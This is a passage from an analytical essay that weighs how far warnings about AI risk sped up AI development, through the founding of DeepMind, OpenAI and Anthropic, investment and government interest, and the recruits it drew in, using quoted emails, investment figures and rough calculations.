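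The evidence doesn't establish that people worried about AI created DeepMind. Ngo joined only in 2018, so he didn't witness the founding, and a founder's earlier talks don't show whether the company depended on them. By the time Ngo arrived, Demis Hassabis held almost all the executive power and had strong scientific views of his own about how to build AGI. He might well have started an AI company without Legg, though perhaps a smaller or later one.

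Legg's conduct suggests he was both worried about AGI and keen to build it. Shortly before Ngo arrived, he had set up one team to work on AGI safety and another, which some employees called the "danger team", to work on AGI itself. Both teams had trouble recruiting because few people at DeepMind took AGI very seriously.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's beginnings are much better documented, because Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and Sam Altman made years of their correspondence public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects those emails and others that OpenAI released itself.

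In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was almost certainly no. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that might hire many of the roughly fifty best researchers. A month later he added that safety should be a "first-class requirement". Altman didn't mention who or what had started him thinking about this, so anyone who blames advocates for OpenAI has to infer that they influenced him.

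Most of the fear in the emails is about who would control AI. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if the company won. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two other founders, described OpenAI's purpose as making the future good and avoiding an "AGI dictatorship", and agreed with Musk that Hassabis might create one. They also worried about AI that nobody could control, and Brockman wrote in 2018 that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies.

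This complicates the case against advocates, who mostly warned that people might lose control of AI. Starting a competitor is a remedy for Google having too much power, but it does little about AI that nobody can control. Still, people worry about a rival's AGI only if they believe AGI may arrive fairly soon, and spreading that belief was a large part of advocates' work.

Private emails are usually better evidence of sincerity than press releases, but Altman's first emails to Musk were also a pitch to a very rich man who had already warned about AI in public. The evidence is stronger when someone lost something by acting on their worry. In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk, their biggest backer, that the company structure under discussion could leave him with "unilateral absolute control" over AGI. He replied within minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made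 a firm commitment to stay.

The founders also used the worry quite deliberately. Musk wrote that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract talented people. When an outsider warned him that publishing everything might be dangerous, Sutskever answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed. Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". And in June 2015 Altman advised holding back a letter calling for regulation until the new project was under way. (He expected more people to support it by then, so this may have been tactics in the letter's favor.)

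They were also thinking about money. PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* quotes private notes from November 2017 in which Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever wanted OpenAI to become a for-profit company with a social mission. He added that if they promised to stay a nonprofit and converted three months later, "then it was a lie". Two months earlier, an intermediary had told Musk that the pair wished to remain a nonprofit. Another note, apparently also Brockman's, reads "What will take me to $1B?" But OpenAI has pointed to a November 2015 email in which Musk himself questioned the nonprofit structure and suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it.

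Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* reports that in May 2026 the jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding promises, and the trial didn't settle who was sincere. Musk said he would appeal.

### Anthropic

Anthropic began in 2021, when Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI after a dispute with its executives. Amodei (2026) gives his reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He entered AI in 2014 hoping to speed up medical research, was working on AI's risks by 2016, and wondered whether to be in the field at all. He came to believe that the danger depends heavily on how companies build AI, and that a company that built it carefully could set an example for the others and so reduce the total risk compared with a world without it.

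That last claim is the counterfactual that an estimator has to test. Amodei wrote this account almost six years after the founding, when his company had a strong incentive to present its history favorably. But his worry predates the company, since he was the lead author of an influential 2016 paper on AI safety problems.

Anthropic's early money came from people with the same concerns. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, invested in the first round. Sam Bankman-Fried's company FTX later bought $500 million of non-voting shares. Some of these investors may have misunderstood what they were funding. Moskovitz reportedly believed that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier of AI, but some employees have said this was never a commitment, only something the company generally tried to do for a while. If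 both accounts are right, Anthropic raised money from people worried about AI partly through an impression it didn't correct, though the evidence for this is other people's recollections of conversations.

### Whether the labs would have existed anyway

Without worry about AI, OpenAI would probably have looked very different in 2015. Musk wanted to announce a billion-dollar commitment to avoid seeming hopeless next to Google and Facebook, and he offered to cover whatever others didn't provide. The actual sums were smaller. The Tech Emails Files, an index of exhibits from the trial, includes a February 2016 email in which Altman asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years. Even so, few ordinary investors would have given that much to a nonprofit with no product.

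The salaries are even stronger evidence of the mission's pull. Shortly after the launch, OpenAI was paying its founding team $275,000 a year plus a small stake in Y Combinator's startups. One researcher had turned down a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook, and a candidate close to joining OpenAI was earning $800,000 at Facebook. Altman reported that DeepMind was planning massive counteroffers for the whole team, and that his recruits felt great because DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. Recruits must have had another reason to give up that much money, and it was largely the mission.

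But within a few years OpenAI could have found money elsewhere. In September 2016 Microsoft offered it $60 million of computing for $10 million, provided that OpenAI helped promote Microsoft's products, and dropped that condition after Musk objected. By January 2018 Brockman reported some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". If worry about AI had played no part, a commercial lab with similar aims might have appeared around then, two or three years later than OpenAI did. Or the same researchers might have stayed at Google and Facebook, which had far more computing power but were less inclined to commit everything to AGI.

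Philanthropists worried about AI risk also supported OpenAI. Coefficient Giving gave it $30 million in 2017 on Holden Karnofsky's recommendation. That September, an associate of Musk's reported that Karnofsky was annoyed by OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit and had possibly offered substantially more money if it stayed a nonprofit. The grant certainly helped, but given the investors Brockman described, it seems very unlikely that OpenAI would have closed without it. Critics say the grant kept OpenAI alive after Musk left in early 2018.

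Tallinn has answered critics on Anthropic by arguing that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. He says that in most alternative histories, ordinary venture capitalists fund Anthropic from the start, as they did several other companies founded by people from OpenAI. He thinks the founders could have raised as much without him and Moskovitz, perhaps at a better price, but didn't want profit-seeking investors to shape the early strategy.

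Tallinn is defending his own decision, but the facts mostly support him. Amodei's team had built the best language model in the world, and investors put far larger sums into Anthropic once it sought them. If he is right, the investors' counterfactual acceleration is close to zero, as it was for the spare investor in the worked example on dividing the blame. He also argues that his gains from AI pay for AI safety grants, which are more needed in worlds where AI moves fast, and that he has more money in those worlds. An estimate that counts the investment against him should also count those grants in his favor.

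Tallinn's argument is weaker on recruiting. He concedes that pointing to investors who shared their worries may have helped the founders attract their first employees. He also accepts that the criticism is fair if one chooses as though everyone in a similar position will choose the same way. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, turned down the chance to invest, mainly to avoid signaling approval of Anthropic's plans or becoming biased in its favor. Tallinn saw merit in this reasoning, but says that when he tries to imagine a world in which he had declined, it isn't obviously better.

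Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over a disagreement in which safety played a large part. If they hadn't been worried about AI, they might have stayed, and Anthropic might not exist. The right comparison may therefore be with a world in which they kept building larger models at OpenAI. That world would have one fewer leading competitor but a stronger OpenAI, and it isn't clear whether AI would have advanced faster or slower.

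The later foundings also depended on the earlier ones. Musk funded OpenAI because he was afraid of DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Suppose that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would have existed without DeepMind, and that together the three labs brought dangerous AI forward by 18 months. Attributing all 18 months to DeepMind's founding and 12 of those same months to OpenAI's, then adding the two, would count 30 months of acceleration when only 18 occurred.

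### How far behind the rivals were

An observer in 2018 would probably have concluded that OpenAI hardly mattered. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, Google's main AI research group at the time, had around 100,000 GPUs (the chips labs use to train AI), compared with OpenAI's 600. Musk wrote in early 2018 that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". In December 2018 he put its chance of being relevant at 0%.

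In 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, then by far the most capable language model. Its rivals had more chips and money, and they had the transformer, the Google design on which GPT-3 was based. But they weren't convinced that making language models much larger was worth the cost. So we can't judge how replaceable a lab is just by counting its competitors' resources.

The argument for a large acceleration rests mainly on this period. Anthropic's harshest critics point out that Amodei led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 while others at OpenAI suggested going more gradually. In January 2020 his group also published the paper on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and size. Most of Anthropic's seven founders co-wrote the paper. These critics argue that no other company was ready to train models on text at that scale. Even after GPT-3, Google's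 head of AI research, Jeff Dean, couldn't persuade its executives to spend much more on language models, and they changed course only after ChatGPT. Without the rapid progress, Microsoft might not have invested its first billion dollars in OpenAI, which might then have run short of computing power. One such critic guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

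Ngo adds detail that makes this more believable. He reports that Amodei led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 GPUs, and had justified the push for larger models partly by arguing that safety research needed a model that could discuss human values. DeepMind's leaders thought AI would have to learn by acting in virtual worlds, and paid fairly little attention to GPT-2.

But "at least a few years" is a guess, and some of the evidence supports a smaller number. Google's executives were slow to act, but many researchers there understood what was happening, and transformers were public from 2017. Computing power was getting cheaper, so each year more groups could afford the same experiment, and somebody would have tried it. My estimate from the record would be one to three years for a good public chatbot. The top of that range depends heavily on how stubborn Google's executives would have remained.

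Estimates also have to separate the acceleration from GPT-3 from the acceleration caused by founding Anthropic. GPT-3 came out while its makers worked for OpenAI, and they would have been just as responsible for it if they had all retired afterwards. Anthropic's founding is responsible only for its effects from 2021 on, when the field was already more crowded.

### Whether the releases made others hurry

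The time a rival takes to catch up with a lab can also understate how far the lab brought a milestone forward, because the lab's work may have helped the rival. Suppose a company reaches a milestone a year after the lab, but only because it read the lab's papers or started work after seeing the lab's result. Without the lab, it might have taken three years instead of one, in which case the observed gap is two years too small.

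There is good evidence of copying and hurrying from the start. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms directly in a project on simulated running and jumping. Six months later Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Musk's car company Tesla, warned that a lab too poor to compete with Google but still publishing its research might be "making things worse" by helping Google for free. Karpathy stated the danger clearly, years before GPT-3, but his remedy was to attach OpenAI to Tesla so that it could compete with Google.

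Geoffrey Irving did as much as a model release to push DeepMind toward language models. He moved there from OpenAI, knowing of larger unreleased models, and urged his new colleagues to catch up. DeepMind began work on its first large language model in 2020. ChatGPT later alarmed Google's executives in a way that GPT-3 hadn't and brought a great deal of money into the field.

Anthropic's record is more mixed. Ngo credits it with choosing not to release its chatbot, Claude, before ChatGPT appeared. This may have delayed the boom, although only until OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since then Anthropic has competed hard. Amodei acknowledges that a company's example works better if the company is in the lead, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

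### From one lab's head start to the whole field

Bringing a chatbot forward by a year doesn't necessarily bring dangerous AI forward by a year, because rivals can catch up and an earlier chatbot doesn't speed up other steps, such as building chip factories. An estimate therefore needs a rate for converting the time one lab gains into the time the whole field gains.

Anthropic's latest decision allows a rough calculation. The company is now at the frontier, and in November 2026 it announced a delay in pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement. The delay runs for at least six weeks, from November to January, to give the company time to improve its security and the model's alignment.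 Amodei said he might extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a delay can hurt a company and make little difference to the world. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the median estimate of the delay's effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive is 2 to 3 days, based on a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low.

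Six weeks is 42 days, and the middle of the range is 2.5 days, so the conversion rate is

2.5 / 42 ≈ 0.06.

About 6% of the delay reaches the whole field. If a head start works like a delay in reverse, a lab that gets a year ahead of where it would otherwise have been brings dangerous AI forward by 0.06 × 365, or about 22 days. Using 2 or 3 days instead of 2.5 gives 17 or 26 days.

That rate would make the harm from any one lab quite small, cutting even the three-year guess about OpenAI to about two months. But there are several reasons to doubt that it applied between 2015 and 2022.

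The most important reason is that there were fewer rivals. When several companies are within months of each other and one waits, the others keep advancing. If only one lab is seriously pursuing an approach, nobody makes up for the time it loses, and the rate approaches 100% until somebody else starts. OpenAI was close to that position on large language models in 2019. Copying raises the rate further, because a leader that publishes its methods helps the others advance too.

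Anthropic also only postponed one training run. Its researchers are still working, on smaller experiments and on the models they already have. A lab that never existed does no research at all, although its staff would have done some elsewhere. (One reader of the announcement wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one group of models and was about to spend the computing power on later stages anyway. If so, the delay is partly a normal pause and tells us even less about removing a lab.)

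Other delays in the same group's model have much larger effects. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to study a rule requiring companies to wait before using each new AI model for AI research. A 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. In both cases the delay is more than 200% of the wait because the rule slows down one AI model after another, while a single late training run happens once. A lab that releases better models and publishes useful methods year after year also has a repeated effect, so 6% may be too low for such a lab even in 2026.

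There is also a case for a lower rate, because an early lead has many years to fade. A world without OpenAI might have caught up quickly on better hardware, but that depends on the overhang argument, which is too doubtful to justify lowering the rate to 6%.

The following figures show how much depends on the choice.

| Lab's head start | Rate 6% | Rate 25% | Rate 50% | Rate 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
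| 1 year | 22 days | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year |
| 3 years | 2 months | 9 months | 18 months | 3 years |

For OpenAI's work up to 2022, a rate between 25% and 100% seems more reasonable than 6%. With a head start of one to three years, that gives three months to three years of acceleration. For Anthropic's founding, the rate and the head start should both be lower because OpenAI and then Google were close competitors, so the acceleration might be a few weeks or a few months. These ranges are judgments about the labs' whole effect. Advocates are responsible for only some of it, depending on how much their warnings led to the labs being founded.

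### What careful leaders may have improved

The estimate should weigh the months of acceleration against the possible benefits. If people who worry about AI run a leading lab, they may make it safer, and other labs may copy them. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and gives recruiting as an example. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of some responsible practice. He asks those candidates to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says that after a few do, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

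He names no company or practice in that passage, which makes it hard to check, but some public examples might fit. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy tying stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and DeepMind soon published their own. Anthropic's example wasn't their only reason, because the British government had asked leading companies for such policies before its AI summit, though Anthropic had also lobbied for the idea in government. More recently, OpenAI echoed Amodei's call for guardrails when he announced the training delay and called for legislation (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

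Critics say these policies are too weak, because the company that writes them can also change them, and that they helped delay real regulation. In 2024 Anthropic opposed parts of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI developers to take reasonable care against catastrophes. It wanted the state to act mainly after harm had occurred. After the bill was amended, Anthropic cautiously supported it, but the governor vetoed it. An estimate has to include this kind of lobbying and the times Anthropic supported rules that other companies opposed.

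Mowshowitz (2026) objects more broadly, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that by racing toward superintelligence in order to lead on safety, Anthropic encourages others to race on both. This is a bad trade if the leading labs' safety practices are still inadequate, as Mowshowitz thinks they are. Amodei says that a company that is not in first place can still set an example, though a less powerful one.

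Some defenders of the labs argue that if people worried about AI didn't build it, less careful people would. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on the training delay, suggested as an illustration that things might have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, and 60% if somebody else does. On those numbers, it would be a mistake for Anthropic to stop on its own.

The same numbers can be used to estimate how much a careful lab can speed up AI before it does more harm than good. Suppose the lab has one chance in four of being the company that matters most when AI becomes dangerous. It then improves the odds of a good outcome by a quarter of 20 percentage points, or 5 points. Suppose also that each month of lost preparation lowers the odds by half a point. The lab does more good than harm as long as it brings dangerous AI forward by less than 10 months. Bringing it forward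 by 22 days would lower the odds by about 0.4 points, so the lab would clearly be worthwhile, but 18 months would lower them by 9 points, which is more than the lab adds.

The result depends heavily on the 20-point gap, which comes from someone sympathetic to Anthropic. If the real gap is 4 points, the lab breaks even at two months. The gap should also compare Anthropic with what its founders would otherwise have done, which may have been to argue for caution inside OpenAI. Someone who thinks the founders could have made OpenAI nearly as careful should use a much smaller gap than someone who doubts it because they tried for several years and left.

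## Testing whether warnings attracted investment and government interest

A handful of people can found a lab, but thousands of investors and many governments have since put money into AI, and many of them have also heard the warnings. Arguing that AI is dangerous because it will be immensely powerful also suggests to investors and governments that it is worth having. Those who believe AI will be powerful but dismiss the danger may decide to acquire it before someone else does.

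People with very different politics believe warnings about AI have attracted investment and government interest on a large scale. This is hard to check because warnings tend to come out just after AI has done something impressive, which attracts money by itself.

### Who makes the claim

Landau-Taylor (2025) makes the broadest version of this argument in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay for Palladium magazine. He argues that people who feared AI convinced software entrepreneurs that it was the key to the future, which inspired several labs, and that they are now repeating the mistake with governments. He thinks that if the US government came to see AI as too dangerous to leave to private companies, it would develop AI for military purposes, as he says it has done with every powerful new technology for a century, rather than regulate it to a halt.

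Landau-Taylor says he raised the problem in 2013 with two leaders of the movement around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings. Both agreed that raising awareness might well inspire people to speed up AI research, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh this effect. If he remembers correctly, the leaders foresaw the risk, but we can't learn from the conversation how much investment followed.

Critics of the technology industry argue that talk of doom works as advertising. In *Afraid of AI?* (2023), a Los Angeles Times column, Brian Merchant argued that OpenAI gains from frightening people because users want to try a service that might "unravel the world" and companies buy it for fear that competitors will adopt it first. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* says that "the paranoia is the marketing." The computer scientist Cal Newport calls the practice "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*,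 he imagines Ford publishing a slick report on the chance that its trucks will burst into flames, and regretting that it can't do anything about it while less cautious carmakers exist.

Most of these examples are statements by companies, which would promote themselves whether or not advocates existed. Critics extend the accusation to advocates with the term "criti-hype", which means criticism that takes a company's grandest claims about its product at face value and so helps to spread them. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* credits the term to the historian of technology Lee Vinsel. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists the concern that well-meaning academics and campaigners who talk about existential risk may be accidentally promoting corporate interests.

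Some critics worry more that warnings about AI will attract governments than that they will attract customers. The 2023 *Nature* editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" argued that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to build it. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", a series of essays arguing that AGI was plausible by 2027, that it would decide the balance of military power, and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. Because Aschenbrenner took the dangers of AI seriously, opponents of the race often cite the essays as an example of a warning that encouraged one.

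In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reply that there is no evidence that talk of existential risk increased investment. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the worry. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized a well-known open letter on AI risk, so they aren't neutral. But they are right that critics have mostly asserted the effect without testing it.

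### Comparing the dates

If warnings attract a lot of money, investment should rise faster after a major warning than before it. The table lists warnings and product events alongside investment figures from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) and large cloud companies' spending from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*.

| Year | Corporate AI investment, $ billion (change) | Cloud companies' capital spending, $ billion | Events |
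|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 14.6 | | |
| 2014 | 19.0 (+31%) | | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* |
| 2015 | 25.4 (+34%) | | |
| 2016 | 33.8 (+33%) | | DeepMind's AlphaGo beats a Go champion |
| 2017 | 53.7 (+59%) | | |
| 2018 | 79.6 (+48%) | | |
| 2019 | 103.3 (+30%) | | |
| 2020 | 221.9 (+115%) | 97 | GPT-3 |
| 2021 | 360.7 (+63%) | 131 | |
| 2022 | 253.3 (−30%) | 159 | ChatGPT (November) |
| 2023 | 201.0 (−21%) | 154 | GPT-4 (March), open letters (March and May) |
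| 2024 | 253.0 (+26%) | 241 | "Situational Awareness" |
| 2025 | 581.7 (+130%) | 416 | |
| 2026 | | 777 (forecast) | |

Bostrom's book had no visible effect on investment, which grew by about a third in each of the two years after it came out, as it had in the year of publication. If the book had raised investment in 2015 by 20%, growth without it would have had to fall to about 11% that year, and the book's effect would have had to offset that fall almost exactly. The book may have had a slower effect, since readers of a difficult book can take years to act on it, but by 2017 AlphaGo had given investors another reason to be excited.

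The effect of the open letters is harder to judge, because annual figures can't separate it from the effect of a product launched the same month. On March 29, 2023, Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported on the letter calling for a six-month ban on creating more powerful AI. The letter was a reaction to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. On May 30, Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, covered a second statement, about the risk of extinction.

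Total corporate AI investment fell in 2023, but Swoboda and colleagues cite figures showing that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion. Microsoft's $10 billion deal with OpenAI, announced in January before either letter, may account for two-fifths of that. Capital spending rose sharply in 2024. Data centers take time to plan, so the increase could have been a response to ChatGPT, GPT-4 or the letters. An analyst at Synergy Research Group, which tracks the industry, told CIO Dive that both capital spending and the computing capacity added each quarter had jumped after ChatGPT's launch.

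The investment series in Our World in Data's *Global corporate investment in AI* (2026) covers deals involving privately held AI companies. It leaves out public funding and what companies spend internally on research and infrastructure. One large deal can cause a spike, and interest rates affect the totals. Capital spending data cover much of the missing infrastructure but include some spending unrelated to AI. Adding the two series would count some money twice, because AI companies use what they raise to rent computers from the cloud companies.

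Capital spending has kept climbing in 2026. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, up 84% from a year earlier, and plan to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* gives a forecast of $957 billion in 2026 for nine companies, four of them Chinese.

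### How investors reacted

Share prices allow a finer test than yearly totals because they move within days of news. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, measured each company's exposure to generative AI, meaning how much of its employees' work the technology could do. Buying shares in the most exposed companies and betting against the least exposed earned 5% in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, as investors reacted to a product they could try for themselves.

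Companies' filings also suggest that the product attracted investors. In *A trillion dollars race*, Pietrzak found that US companies that mentioned ChatGPT in their filings between January and May 2023 had unusual share price movements, with technology companies consistently gaining. But companies list dangers in filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a paragraph about AI risk doesn't show that the risk attracted anyone.

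The most useful evidence would come from an event that made people more worried about AI without telling them anything new about its abilities. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) studied one such event from November 2023, when OpenAI's board abruptly removed Altman and the press reported disagreements over safety. They compared companies with good and bad ratings for handling social risks such as data privacy. The badly rated companies did worse after the news, especially if they were heavily exposed to AI. They had also done worse after ChatGPT's launch, falling behind by 4 percentage points in two weeks.

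So investors seem to have counted danger against a company, contrary to the advertising theory. But Ceccarelli and Wang left out technology companies, and the dangers they had in mind were data breaches and lawsuits. An investor might sell shares in a careless insurer that uses AI and still be attracted by a warning that a lab's next model could take over the world.

A direct test would compare the share prices of AI developers and chipmakers before and after the extinction statement. But Nvidia's market value first touched $1 trillion on the day the statement came out, six days after the company had forecast far higher sales than analysts expected, so crediting the statement with any rise in AI shares that week would probably be wrong. Event studies like this also miss gradual changes of mind, and by 2023 many investors had heard the argument for years.

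### Whether frightening products sell better

The advertising theory gets some support from the fact that companies don't usually tell people their product might kill them. A reader replying to Newport pointed out that fossil fuel companies knew about grave risks in the 1970s and went to great lengths to hide them. If AI companies do the reverse, they believe what they are saying, expect to gain from it, or both. Merchant accused Altman of marketing by fear in 2023. Altman has since accused Anthropic of the same thing over its Mythos model, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Altman is an industry insider, but he also competes with Anthropic.

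Merchant's own evidence suggests that the threat of extinction isn't what sells AI. He cites the historian David Noble, who found that managers in the 1970s and 1980s automated their factories largely because they feared being left behind. Those managers had heard that the machines would save labor, not that they would end the world. The claims most likely to move a manager today are similar, such as OpenAI's 2023 finding that at least half the tasks in about 19% of jobs were exposed to language models, and AI safety campaigners contribute little to such claims.

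The history of other technologies supports the same conclusion. Railways and the commercial internet both produced investment manias without any warnings of extinction. People have warned for years about engineered viruses, but no comparable boom followed, presumably because there is no good way to make money from a pandemic. Warnings might still increase investment in a technology that is already promising, and a survey experiment would be more useful than history for testing this. Researchers could show investors or corporate buyers the same description of an AI product, add a warning about catastrophe for half of the participants, and ask them all how much they would pay.

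### Governments and the race with China

Governments may respond to warnings more strongly than investors do, since the danger itself can make a state want a technology. The atomic bomb is the obvious precedent. henryaj recalls that the physicist Leo Szilard first kept the idea of a chain reaction quiet and urged colleagues to do the same, then pushed the US government to build a bomb once he feared that Germany was building one. But the warning by itself did less than people tend to remember. The 1939 letter that Szilard got Albert Einstein to sign led at first to a committee with $6,000 for research. The huge program came after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible.

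Much of the AI race came before "Situational Awareness", the essay that critics blame for it. China adopted a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Stanford HAI reports an estimate that Chinese government funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. henryaj thinks American companies spurred on Chinese ones by scaling up language models, which is an effect of products rather than warnings.

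Aschenbrenner's essay could still have made the race more intense. In November 2024, five months after it came out, a commission that advises Congress on China made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation. The timing and language are consistent with the essay's influence, but the commission's job was already to look for risks from China, and Altman had used the same comparison in a 2015 email to Musk. Showing influence would require drafts, testimony or interviews in which the officials involved say that Aschenbrenner changed their minds.

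The essay's effect on private investment is easier to trace. Aschenbrenner went on to run an investment fund, also called Situational Awareness. *What just happened?* reports that the fund has invested $400 million to disrupt a bottleneck in chip production. This clearly links an argument about AI's power to money for building it, though some of that money would surely have gone into AI anyway. The $400 million is about 0.07% of corporate AI investment in 2025.

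If officials had wanted AI mainly because of the warnings, their interest should have fallen when they began taking the warnings less seriously. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* describes how international summits concentrated on safety in 2023 and 2024, then moved away from existential risk in Paris in 2025. Interest in building AI didn't fall. Weeks before the Paris summit, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan for up to $500 billion of data centers, at the White House, and in March China announced a $138 billion state fund for AI and other technologies. A defender of Landau-Taylor could answer that officials still believed AI would be powerful but no longer worried that it would be dangerous, which is what he feared. Even so, private companies were still paying for most of the American build-out in late 2026, and his prediction that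 the government would take over the research has not yet come true.

### Revenue and performance

The main rival explanation is that investors could see AI working and customers paying for it, which would have given them good reason to invest even if they had never heard of existential risk. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Stanford HAI estimates that generative AI was adopted by about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. It also reports that by early 2026 OpenAI's revenue was running at $25 billion a year and Anthropic's at $19 billion. In *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX*, Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that generative AI was adding $50 billion a quarter to the revenue of the large cloud companies, with some of the services growing by over 150% a year.

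This explanation also accounts for the timing of the investment better than warnings do. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had been making their arguments for years while investors mostly ignored AGI. The investment came after the public could use the technology, and it kept growing as revenue grew.

Still, revenue doesn't fully explain the investment. Generative AI was bringing the cloud companies about $50 billion a quarter, or $200 billion a year, less than half of what they spent on infrastructure in 2025. That spending may be reasonable, since data centers last for years and sales are growing quickly, but it depends on expectations. In July 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI researchers had founded, raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion before releasing a product. People who invest on those terms are relying on their expectations of what AI will become. Warnings are one possible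 source of those expectations, along with optimistic predictions from lab executives and the steady improvement of the models.

### How large an effect could be hiding

The figures make it very unlikely that investment suddenly doubled after any of these warnings, but they can't rule out much smaller effects. Corporate AI investment has changed by anything from −30% to +130% in a year, so nobody would notice if warnings had added 1%, and even a 10% increase could go undetected.

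An effect that small would still be large compared with the money spent on safety. Yearly AI safety spending has no agreed total, partly because labs don't report theirs separately. The table therefore compares the effect with both the $150 million that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away in 2025, which is certainly too low as a total, and an assumed total of $1 billion.

| Share of 2025 investment due to warnings | Amount | Compared with $150 million | Compared with $1 billion | Spending brought forward by |
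|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $580 million | 4 times | 0.6 times | less than a day |
| 1% | $5.8 billion | 39 times | 6 times | 7 days |
| 10% | $58 billion | 388 times | 58 times | 10 weeks |

The last column converts money into time. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* found that capital spending had grown by 70% a year since that release. If AI spending as a whole grows at that rate, and warnings account for a share s of it every year, spending reaches any given level earlier by

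−ln(1 − s) / ln(1.7) years.

For s = 0.01, that is 0.019 years, or about a week. Spending is growing so fast that it would have reached the higher level a week later anyway, so the same 1% that looks alarming in dollars is a modest change in timing.

Warnings probably affect AI progress less than they affect spending, since progress also depends on ideas and on how fast factories can make chips. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late. When suppliers are already struggling to keep up, some of any extra spending just raises prices.

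Investment totals could hide an effect of warnings on early funding. In 2016, 0.1% of corporate AI investment was $34 million, more than the $20 million a year that Altman was asking Musk to give OpenAI. Warnings could therefore have attracted all the funding for a frontier lab without visibly changing the totals. That funding belongs in the estimate of the labs' effects, and including it here too would double-count any acceleration already attributed to OpenAI. For investment since 2023, allowing a few days of acceleration for all the warnings together seems reasonable, with ten weeks as a pessimistic case that the evidence doesn't exclude.

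## Tracing recruits who advanced AI capabilities

Money speeds up AI development only if people know how to spend it, and field-building teaches much of what they need to know. MATS, for example, trains its fellows to run experiments on language models and introduces them to people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Those skills and contacts are just as useful to someone who wants to make models more capable.

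Some recruits take jobs building models straight away, others do so after a few years on a safety team, and a few start companies. A recruit can also spend a whole career on safety and still discover something that makes AI products better. Job records don't show such contributions, but the best-known example, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), may have advanced AI capabilities more than all the job changes combined.

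### Where alumni go

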